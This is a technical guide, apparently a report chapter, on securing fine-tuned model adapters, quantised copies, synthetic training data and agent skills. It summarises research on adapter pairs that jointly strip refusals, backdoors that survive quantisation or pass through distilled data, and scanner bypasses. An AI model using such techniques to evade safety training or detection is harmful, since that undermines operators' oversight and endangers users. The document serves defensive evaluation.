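Loading two adapters adds both updates to the base weights W, so the running model uses W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂. Testing each adapter alone covers W + s₁B₁A₁ and W + s₂B₂A₂, but not their combination. In a simplified example, a model refuses any request with an internal danger score above 5, and a request scores 10. Two adapters that each lower the score by 3 would pass separately, because each leaves it at 7. Together they lower it to 4, and the model complies.

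Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, built a pair of adapters that interact harmfully, one for writing style and one for maths. With either adapter alone, Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. With both merged, it complied with 100% according to one automatic judge and 91.1% according to another. The requests were plainly worded and contained no trigger. The merged model still answered harmless questions and scored slightly higher than the original on general knowledge, so a capability test would not have exposed the problem. A detector that examines adapters one at a time classified similar adapters, built for Llama 3 8B, as benign.

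Ding also merged each adapter with an unrelated coding adapter to check whether merging alone caused the harm. The baseline in this control matches the paper's Llama 3 8B results on HarmBench, a harder set of requests, so the comparison here uses those results. Compliance was 16.0% with the coding adapter alone, 16.4% when it was merged with the style adapter, and 4.3% when it was merged with the maths adapter, compared with 60.5% for the style and maths adapters together. This suggests that the specific pair caused the harm, though the control tested only one unrelated adapter.

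Image models have the same weakness. *LoRango* (2026) reports attack success rates of 97.9% and 98.7% for matched pairs of adapters on two image generators, compared with 2.8–4.6% for single adapters. Researchers built these pairs for their experiments, so the results don't show how common such pairs are on public hubs.

Harmless adapters can also interfere with each other. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four such adapters into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. At full strength, the merge lowered the model's score on a school maths test from 70.7% to 60.3% and on a coding test from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, the model scored 70.5% in maths and 56.1% in coding. The configuration record should therefore include the strength of each adapter.

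The effect on safety also depends on the base model. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that merging in a harmless maths skill didn't increase harmful compliance on two models with strong safety training, but did increase it on a third with weaker safety training. The two strong models looked about equally safe on fixed prompts, but one was much easier to break with attacks that adapted to the model, mostly because of a weakness already in its base model. A fixed list of harmful prompts is therefore only a minimum test for a merged model.

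### The number of pairs

A collection of n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For the platform this is

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 = 4,999,950,000.

A 50-question test took Aharon and colleagues about three minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing every pair would take one processor about 28,500 years.

The platform can ignore pairs of adapters made for different base models. If its adapters were spread evenly over 20 base models, 249,950,000 pairs would remain, and testing them would still take about 1,400 years. Ding also got similar results with sets of three and four adapters, and 100,000 adapters form about 167 trillion sets of three.

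Since exhaustive testing is impossible, the platform has to limit which combinations run or what they can do:

| Policy | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid merging by default | Users lose useful combinations | Merges that people make on their own machines |
| Approve listed combinations | Tests for every entry, repeated when a part changes | Faults that the tests don't detect |
| Test a combination at first use | A delay for the first user, and computing time that grows with demand | Hidden triggers, and small changes that a short test can't measure |
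| Restrict what merged models may do | Merged models are less useful | Harmful text, which a model can write without tools or private data |

A list of tested combinations is practical for popular adapters. The 200 most-used adapters for one base model form 19,900 pairs, which one processor could test in about 41 days at three minutes per pair. Combinations of less popular adapters are better tested when a user first requests them. If users requested 500 new combinations a day, testing them would take 25 processor-hours a day.

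Even a short test would expose a pair like Ding's, because a model that complies with 91% of harmful requests would comply with about 18 out of 20 on average. A short test would probably miss a pair that also needs a trigger phrase, and it can't reliably measure a five-point change in behaviour.

The platform should probably forbid merging on its own servers by default, allow listed combinations, and test others on request. It can deny a new combination access to tools and private data until that combination has passed a longer test. The platform can't control what people do with downloaded files, but each adapter's page can name the exact configuration the platform tested. The company needs only one adapter, so it loses nothing by forbidding merges with any other. Its loading software should refuse any configuration that isn't on the approved list.

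### Quantised and converted copies

At 4 bits, quantisation rounds every weight to one of 16 values. The converted copy's weights are W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Like an adapter, E changes weights throughout the model, but normally nobody has chosen it for its effect on behaviour.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their converted copies. On 400 disguised harmful requests, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. In another test, which supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B did worse than the original, continuing into harmful content 24.2% of the time compared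 with 18.0%.

To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones of equal size. These had almost no effect on average, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. Copies in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for GGUF files, showed no significant shift in either model. Because two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently, a version record needs to include more than "4-bit".

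Quality tests are a poor substitute for safety tests on a converted copy. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In 10 of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality improved or stayed within about two points of the original. Seven of those 10 were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller drop in refusals. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7% of harmful medical requests, compared with 37.3% for the original, while its score on medical knowledge questions fell by only 1.7%.

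8-bit copies seem safer where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant shift after correction for the number of tests. That is encouraging for the company's 8-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't replace a test of the actual copy.

An attacker can also exploit the conversion. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised. If the platform offers converted copies, it has to test them as well as the original upload.

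Some settings reduce precision without changing any stored file. A model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a working memory called the KV cache, and an operator can store these at fewer bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the share of refusals that turned into compliance when only this setting changed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the share was 2.4% at 8 bits, 5.3% at 4 bits and 72.2% at 2 bits. At 3 bits, the model refused more often overall, yet 12.0% of its original refusals became compliance. The cache setting belongs in the configuration record too.

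### Comparing a copy with its original

The company should give both versions the same prompts and count the changes in each direction. If b prompts change from refusal to compliance, c change from compliance to refusal, and there are n prompts in total, then

shift in compliance = (b − c) / n.

For Kaya's Llama copy, b was 13 and c was 54, so the shift was (13 − 54)/400, or about −10 percentage points. If the conversion had no overall effect, each changed prompt would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million trials.

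A few changed answers are weak evidence on their own. In one of Kaya's tests, the 8-bit copies changed the judge's label on 3–10% of prompts, but changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. A sample of 400 prompts is also small enough that a two-point shift could easily go unnoticed, since the 95% interval for the ten-point drop ran from about 6 to 14 points.

The measuring method has to stay the same for both versions, and people should check some of its labels. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, but after calibration against human labels, the estimated rise in harmful compliance was 2.6 points. With the 8-bit method they used, a model's answers also depended on which other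 prompts were in the same batch, so both versions should receive the prompts in identical batches.

### When the base model changes

Combining an adapter with a revised base model produces a different model that nobody has tested. The adapter's file checks remain valid because its files haven't changed, but its earlier behavioural test results no longer apply.

Sometimes an old adapter doesn't fit the new base model and fails to load, which is at least easy to notice. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an upgrade in which the new base model has fewer layers, different matrices inside most of them, and a different numbering of its vocabulary.

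An adapter can load on an updated base model without any error message and still perform worse than before. Xu, Xu and colleagues (*ReLoRA*, 2026) trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, then updated the base model four times by training it further on new material. The old adapter performed worse on every updated version than on the original, but still better than no adapter.

A quick check may not reveal that an adapter doesn't match the base model. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter that a hub page listed as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its settings file listed Llama 3 as the base. On ten short prompts, it changed the model's output by about as much as sound adapters did. When they added it to their merge of four adapters, the maths score fell from 61.5% to 38.1%.

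In a sample of public adapters found by searching for two popular base models, 41 of the 62 that loaded listed a different base from the one searched for. Many of these presumably work well on the base they list. The platform can catch these mismatches with little effort by comparing the settings file with the hub page, and the company can compare the adapter's record with the base-model hash in its contract.

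Apple has applied a strict version of this rule to the language model built into its devices. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its training toolkit, because each version matches particular releases of the system model. It also recommends a standard evaluation that developers can repeat for each model version. The rule now matters only for version 26 of Apple's operating systems, because Apple confirmed in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that it no longer supports adapters from version 27 onwards.

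Retraining is practical for one adapter but takes a lot of processor time for many. Xu and colleagues estimate about 4 processor-hours per adapter, or 8,000 hours for 2,000 adapters, and some of their own runs took far longer. Continuing from the old adapter was faster than starting again. But a retrained adapter may keep a backdoor from the old one, so it needs the full set of tests.

### A test matrix for the company's adapter

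Suppose the company wants to run its base model at 4 bits to save memory, with the contractor's adapter kept separate. It prepares four sets of prompts:

- 1,000 past customer questions
- 400 harmful requests
- 400 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- the 10,000 probe prompts from the backdoor tests

| Configuration | Tests | Compare with | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone, 16 bits | All four prompt sets | No earlier result | Reference only |
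| Base model and adapter, 16 bits | All four sets and the trigger scanner | Base model alone | May run if it passes |
| 4-bit base model, separate adapter | All four sets and the trigger scanner | Base model and adapter at 16 bits | May run if it passes |
| The same 4-bit configuration with an 8-bit KV cache | Customer questions, harmful requests and harmless requests | The 4-bit configuration with its normal cache | May run if it passes |
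| Adapter merged into the base model, then quantised to 4 bits | All four sets and the trigger scanner | Base model and adapter at 16 bits | Blocked unless the company needs the extra speed and tests it |
| Revised base model with the current adapter | All four sets and the trigger scanner | Current production configuration | Blocked until tested |
| Any configuration with a second adapter | None planned | None | Blocked |

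The four prompt sets produce 11,800 replies, which take about 3.3 hours at one reply per second. The first four configurations would need about 10 hours in total, plus time for the trigger scanner and for people to read the unusual replies. The company blocks the merged copy by default partly because runtime monitoring needs a separate adapter.

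## Screening generated content before it is published or reused

An approved configuration can still produce a wrong refund policy or a picture the company has no right to use, so its output needs checking too. How thoroughly anyone can check it depends mainly on when the model produces it.

### Content made in advance and content made live

If a model writes its answers in advance, the company can store them, hash them like any other files and have people read them. Customers then see exactly the text a reviewer approved. A live answer doesn't exist until a customer asks the question, so nobody can review it beforehand. The company can only test the model on similar questions, filter each answer before sending it and monitor the answers that pass the filter.

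Valve separates AI-generated content on Steam, its online shop for computer games, into two categories. Its *Content Survey*, which developers complete before release, defines pre-generated content as anything they create with the help of AI tools during development, such as art, code or sound. Valve reviews this as it does other content, including checking for illegal or infringing material. The same rules apply to live-generated content, which AI tools create while the game is running, but the developer must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from generating illegal content. Valve currently refuses live-generated adult-only sexual content because it considers the legal and customer risks too great.

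After Valve approves a game, the developer can't edit the survey without contacting Steam Support and explaining what changed. This is weaker than pinning because it locks the developer's answers but not the game's files. Valve therefore relies partly on developers to report changes and on players to report problems.

According to PC Gamer, Valve has since narrowed the disclosure form to content that players consume. GosuGamers quotes artwork, sound and localisation as examples, and reports that the form does not focus on efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools. A company checking its own material needs a wider rule that also covers generated code, which can do damage even if customers never see it.

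Filters for live output miss some harmful replies and block some good ones. Suppose the company's assistant generates 10,000 replies a day and 50 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful replies lets five through every day, and if it wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, it holds back about 100 of them. The company can reduce the problem by preparing answers to common questions in advance. For those questions, the model only picks a stored answer, so the only mistake it can make is picking the wrong one.

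### Reviewing text and media

Suppose the company generates 20,000 answers about its products. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 667 hours, while reading a random sample of 300 would take 10 hours.

If a share p of the answers is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

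p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300, p is about 1%, so if reviewers find no faults in the sample, up to about 200 of the 20,000 answers could still be faulty. One fault in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The formula assumes that reviewers notice every fault they read. If they notice only 80%, the limit for a sample with no reported faults is about 1.25%.

Sampling is much less likely to catch faults that somebody planted in a few items. If five of the 20,000 answers contain a link to a fraudulent site, a sample of 300 has about a 7% chance of including any of them. The company would have to read about 9,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

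The company should therefore combine three kinds of review. A program can search all 20,000 answers for web addresses, phone numbers and prices that aren't on an approved list. People should read every answer that could do serious harm, such as those about refunds or electrical safety. Checking a random sample of the rest is enough, because an occasional clumsy sentence there does little damage.

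The record stored with each answer could look like this:

| Field | Entry for one generated answer |
|---|---|
| Output | The full text and its hash |
| Prompt | The complete prompt, including standing instructions and any documents supplied |
| Model | The configuration identifier, or the dated model name for an API |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed and length limit |
| Review | Programs run, reviewer's name, date and result |
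| Edits | The hash of the version before a person changed it |
| Use | Every page or product where the answer appears |

A provenance label shows people outside the company where an item came from. It can be signed data inside the file or a visible notice. Video Games Chronicle's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content* describes notices of this kind on Steam's store pages. Embedded data is lost when someone takes a screenshot, so a missing label doesn't prove that a person made the item. A label also doesn't show that an item is accurate. Labels are especially useful when someone wants to train a model on a text and needs to know which model wrote it.

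### Training data written by a model

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

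1. Give the teacher a standing instruction that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student from the same base model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model trained on number sequences from a teacher model that prefers owls often names the owl as its favorite animal. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that preferred cats and 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter instead. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. A dataset can therefore seem harmless under one training method but not under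 another, so a screening result should state the training method.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA, partly because it peaked at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues found that this peak came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. Nief and colleagues also found that one student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the standing instruction used in its training, but only 12.9% without it. The company should therefore test an adapter both with the instruction it will use in production and with the one the contractor used in training.

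Number sequences can also transmit more serious traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Student models trained only on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In a second experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

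In these two experiments, the students received the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which give more information than ordinary text does. The backdoor also passed through plain number sequences, but that took 4.5 million of them instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A related student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while a student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as before training. But Feng and colleagues report weak transfer even between different base models, and stronger transfer in a variant where the teacher answers ordinary instructions. Data from that variant can contain faint traces of the teacher's preference even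 after filtering.

Reading or filtering the data doesn't reliably stop a teacher model's trait from passing to a student, because no single example has to contain anything suspicious. The trait slightly shifts the teacher's choices across thousands of examples, which affects a student that started from the same weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain this. A single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if every mention of the trait has been deleted.

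In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested filtering on agents that use software tools. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, had it plan harmless tasks, and discarded every plan that matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete" and "erase". They then trained a student model on the remaining plans. In a simulated system, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its sessions, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions instead.

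Dang and colleagues then had a language model audit the filtered plans. It removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the deletion habit still passed to the students. Results varied widely between training runs, so one good run is weak evidence of safety. The filter may have helped pass on the habit, because it discarded 39–84% of the biased teacher's plans, and the pattern of which tasks remained could contain information.

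Two newer methods look for the trait across a whole dataset. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the standing instruction s that best explains the data, by minimising

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s),

where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's reply, and p is the probability that the base model gives that reply. If the trait came from an instruction, that instruction should give the lowest value. The method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while the best of the existing methods managed 7. It was less reliable when the researchers had created the trait by altering the teacher's internal activity.

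Egan and colleagues need several datasets from the same teacher. They train the same base model on each and compare the changes in its weights. The skills required differ between datasets, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. They estimate the direction of that shared change as

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Exaggerating the change along û should make the model mention the trait openly. The calculation always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to look at the result. The experiments covered animal preferences, which are simpler than a backdoor.

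The company should ask its contractor which model wrote any synthetic training data, and record which base model it was built on. Data is safer if it comes from a different model family or from an unmodified copy of the company's own base model, which has no added trait to pass on. Dang and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour of both teacher and student, so the company should run its full set of tests on the finished adapter even if the data looks clean.

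### Agent skills and generated code

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that adds an ability to an AI agent. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. The security company Snyk (2026) reports that publishing there required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. An installed skill gets all of the agent's permissions, which can include access to files, passwords and email.

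People can read a skill, unlike a model's weights, but too many are uploaded for people to review them all. Snyk saw new skills rise from under 50 a day in mid-January 2026 to over 500 a day in early February. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing one day's 500 uploads would take about 83 hours.

Another security company, Koi, audited every skill on ClawHub early that year. It found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. The documentation for those 335 told users to install an extra program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Snyk scanned a larger collection from ClawHub and a second registry, skills.sh. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, used a published list of security risks for language models and found far fewer malicious skills.

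| Audit | Skills examined | Skills counted | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Every listing judged malicious, including near-copies |
| Koi, by 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (about 7.7%) | Malicious listings found as the registry grew |
| Snyk, any flaw | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) | Scanner findings, including careless mistakes |
| Snyk, critical flaw | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | Scanner findings in the most serious categories |
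| Snyk, confirmed malicious | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Skills that a person confirmed as malicious |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | Skills judged likely to be malicious |

Unit 42 also cites Bitdefender, which found malicious code or instructions in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks.

The counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Snyk's headline describes the 1,467 skills as "malicious payloads", but that number includes non-malicious skills whose authors had, for example, left a password in the text. Snyk's 76 confirmed cases are probably an undercount, because people reviewed only hundreds of skills by hand. Copies also affect the counts. Koi's 341 listings came from four groups of related skills. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if it appeared under a new name or author.

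Snyk's critical-level detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. If those skills were a random sample, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 320 harmless skills flagged in a registry of 10,700. The sample wasn't random, and Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid flagging popular skills, so the rate could be even higher.

The registries added checks after these reports. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenClaw gave users a way to report skills. According to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), OpenClaw also arranged for VirusTotal to scan skills on ClawHub, and skills.sh added scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk. Trail of Bits, itself a security company, found several ways past a separate scanner from Cisco and also described bypassing ClawHub's. A registry's pass is therefore one result to weigh alongside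 those of other checks.

Even daily re-scans of a registry's files would miss changes to outside content that a skill fetches when it runs. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, fetched content that could control the agent.

If the company gives its support assistant skills, it can apply these rules to each one:

- Store a fixed version and read all of its text as instructions to the agent, not just as documentation.
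- Refuse skills that fetch instructions or code when they run, or that need a program from outside the folder.
- Refuse password-protected archives, because scanners can't look inside them.
- Use every main function in a sandbox with dummy passwords. Koi found two skills whose harmful code ran during an ordinary search, not during installation.
- Give the agent only the permissions that the skill needs.

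Generated code needs the same treatment as code from an unknown programmer. A model may have a backdoor like the sleeper agents', so each program it writes needs review, even if its earlier programs were safe. Code that people review and test for security before release is pre-generated content, and the company can store the approved version. An agent that writes a program and runs it immediately produces live content. Nobody can approve that program before it runs, so the agent should run it in a sandbox that has no access to customer records or the network.

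## Deciding whether to release a version

By this stage the company has a long list of verdicts on its contractor's adapter, and some may conflict or fall just short of a threshold. Someone has to use them to decide whether to reject the version, hold it (keep it from running while somebody investigates), release it with limits on what it may do, or release it without special limits.

The company should write its rules before it sees any results, because a team that has waited weeks for an adapter will be tempted to excuse a bad score. In the example below, an exception is permission to run a version despite the finding. The time limits are illustrative.

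| Finding | Outcome | Who may grant an exception | Exception expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files don't match the manifest, or a signature is invalid | Reject | Nobody | – |
| Hidden program, undisclosed code or harmful template | Reject | Nobody | – |
| A phrase that reliably produces harmful replies | Reject | Nobody | – |
| Detector alarm with no working trigger | Hold | Head of security, after a written investigation | 30 days |
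| A required test failed to run | Hold | Head of security | 7 days |
| Quality or refusal rate below the threshold | Hold | Product head and head of security together | 30 days |
| No signature from the maker | Release with limits | Head of security, to relax a limit | 90 days |
| All tests passed, but the model can reach private data or tools | Release with limits | Head of security, to relax a limit | 90 days |
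| All tests passed, and the model only drafts text for staff | Release | None needed | – |

Nobody can waive the first three findings, because each has a better remedy than an exception: a fresh download, a rebuilt file or a newly trained adapter. An exception ends as soon as any part of the configuration changes. Whoever ordered the adapter should not grant the exception.

People can easily mistake a test that didn't run for a pass. Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models*, the manual for a commercial scanner, describes blocking rules, which fail a model, and non-blocking rules, which only record a finding. The command-line tool returns an error code for a failed scan only if the user turns that option on. Customers who call the scanner from their own code have to act on the results themselves. For a Hugging Face model, the scanner fetches the latest version unless the user names another, so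 the result may not apply to the version in storage.

### Why most of the platform's alarms would be false

Suppose that 10 of the platform's 100,000 adapters are bad, and that a test finds 88% of bad adapters. The 88% matches the result of a scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which found 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors. Nobody knows how many adapters on any hub are bad.

If N is the number of adapters, p the share that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

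true alarms = Npd, and false alarms = N(1 − p)f.

| Result | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10 |
| Bad adapters found | 9 | 9 |
| Bad adapters missed | 1 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 47% |
| Review time at 30 minutes per alarm | 504 hours | 9 hours |

The test finds the same nine adapters in both cases, but at the higher false alarm rate a reviewer must examine about 115 alarms to find one of them. Reviewers who see that many false alarms are likely to start dismissing alarms. For this platform, cutting the false alarm rate matters much more than raising the detection rate from 88% to 98%, which would find one more adapter.

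### Why one company should weigh the costs differently

The company has only one adapter, so a 1% false alarm rate gives it a 1% chance of a needless investigation. It can therefore use much more sensitive tests. If it ran five independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless adapter would have about a 23% chance of setting off at least one. Investigating the false alarm might take the company a few days. On the platform, the same five tests would flag about 23,000 harmless adapters.

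The cost of a mistake matters as well. Let K be the cost of holding a harmless version and L the cost of releasing a bad one. If holding a bad version prevents the harm, holding is cheaper on average when the chance that the version is bad exceeds

K / (K + L).

Suppose an investigation costs the company $5,000 and a leak of customer records would cost $1 million. The company should then hold the adapter and investigate if the chance that it is bad is above 0.5%. If the chance was 1 in 10,000 before testing, as on the platform, an alarm from the test with the 1% false alarm rate raises it to 0.9%. The company should therefore investigate, even though the alarm is almost certainly false.

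Most adapters on the platform have few users. If a bad adapter did $100,000 of harm on average, the break-even chance would be 4.8%, and investigating every alarm at $5,000 each would cost more than it saved. The platform needs a cheap second check before it asks a person to investigate.

Under the same assumptions, a pass lowers the chance that an adapter is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 82,000. If the test can detect only half of the kinds of backdoor that attackers use, its overall detection rate is 44%, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 1 in 18,000.

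### What small studies leave open

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a test with a substantial false alarm rate could easily do that by luck. The formula for a faultless sample of generated answers, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also gives the highest plausible false alarm rate when a test flags none of n clean models (a one-sided 95% limit):

| Clean items tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false alarm rate | False alarms on the platform at that rate |
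|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 20,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 252 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The 50 clean adapters correspond to the test set that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for each of their weight classifiers, and the 252 files correspond to the ModelShield sandbox test. Nobody has published a test of a backdoor detector on close to 30,000 clean language models, so a claimed false alarm rate of 0.01% would need very good evidence. These limits also assume that the clean items in the study resemble the ones the platform hosts.

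The platform can measure the test's false alarm rate without knowing which adapters are bad, because bad adapters are presumably so rare that nearly every alarm in a random sample will be false. If the test flags 30 of 3,000 randomly chosen adapters, its false alarm rate is about 1%. If it flags none, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

This method can't measure the detection rate, because that requires known bad examples. Finding 36 of 41 backdoors is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 74% to 95%, even for backdoors of the same kind. The study can't be used to estimate the rate for a new kind of backdoor.

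### When a second test adds evidence

Suppose the platform has two tests, each with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and their mistakes are unrelated. It can combine them in two ways:

| Rule | Bad adapters found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold if either test flags the adapter | 98.6% | 1,990 |
| Hold only if both tests flag it | 77.4% | 10 |

The company should use the stricter rule and hold its adapter if either test flags it. The platform could run the second test only on the 1,009 adapters that the first flagged. That would leave about 10 false alarms but would miss one more bad adapter.

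The calculation is wrong if both tests miss the same backdoors. Together they would then miss 12% of bad adapters, as many as one test alone, rather than the 1.4% that two unrelated tests would miss.

Several published detectors have overlapping weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches. Testing a list of guessed phrases would also miss such a backdoor unless the list contained the exact trigger. BAIT assumes the backdoor produces a fixed reply. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried another detector, ICLScan, it found none of their fixed-reply backdoors unless they supplied the harmful reply. Passing all three detectors would be little evidence against a backdoor that responds to the topic of a conversation and gives a different harmful answer each time.

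Tests can also miss the same problem because they examine the same part of the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes BadEngram, an attack from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that plants a backdoor in a built-in memory some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In one experiment, the attack changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Two detectors that read only the attention matrices would both miss a change confined to that memory.

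Combining tests helps most when they use different evidence, as phrase probes and runtime monitoring do. A team can check whether two tests complement each other by running both on the same set of known bad adapters and counting how many both miss.

### Limits that work even if every test misses

Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding agent and gave it the trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials (its passwords and access keys). The attack worked only if the model could access the credentials, so keeping them out of its reach would have stopped the attack even if no test had found the backdoor.

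The company can build its support assistant around the same idea:

- Permissions. The assistant can look up orders only for the customer who is logged in. Ordinary software enforces this from the login, whatever the model writes. Refunds above $50 go to a person.
- Network access. The machine that runs the model can't open connections to the internet. If the assistant needs an outside service, its requests go through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses.
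- Credentials. A separate service holds the database password and performs the lookup. The password never appears in the model's prompt or on its machine.
- Replies. A filter removes web addresses and phone numbers that aren't on the company's list.

These measures resemble official advice for AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten practices that the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. They include giving agents the fewest permissions they need, using each machine for only one task, and sending network traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but they can also apply to companies that deploy them.

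Limits on access don't stop the model from giving a customer false or harmful advice, but a staged rollout reduces the number of customers affected. If the assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, the company could send 1% of them to the new adapter for a week, which would test it on 700 messages. A fault that affects one message in 100 would almost certainly appear in that sample, but one that affects one in 10,000 would have only a 7% chance of appearing. A backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows might not appear at all, so a rollout without problems is very weak evidence that the adapter has no backdoor.

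All of these limits make an assistant less useful, for example by preventing it from issuing a large refund. The company can relax a limit later, but should treat the change as a new decision. The platform can impose limits only on adapters that run on its own servers.

### Waiting before adopting a new upload

Another protection is to wait a few days before using anything new, which gives other people time to find problems. The evidence comes from ordinary software packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on a group of packages with more than two billion downloads a week. The harmful versions were available for about two hours before the registry removed them. GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security updates.

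Three days may be too short a wait for some attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts William Woodruff's review of ten attacks on software packages. In eight of them, users could install the harmful version for less than a week.

One objection to delaying a new version is that a patient attacker can outlast any delay. ReversingLabs quotes John Strand, who cites the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool, in which the attacker spent years earning trust before adding malicious code. Strand also warns that a delay can hold back an important security fix. GitHub exempts security updates from its delay and acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors.

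Waiting helps with models only when somebody is likely to find the problem in the meantime. Other users and scanners may quickly notice a password-stealing script, as they did with the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but they are much less likely to notice a backdoor in weights. Waiting also doesn't help with the contractor's adapter, because nobody outside the company and the contractor has a copy to examine.

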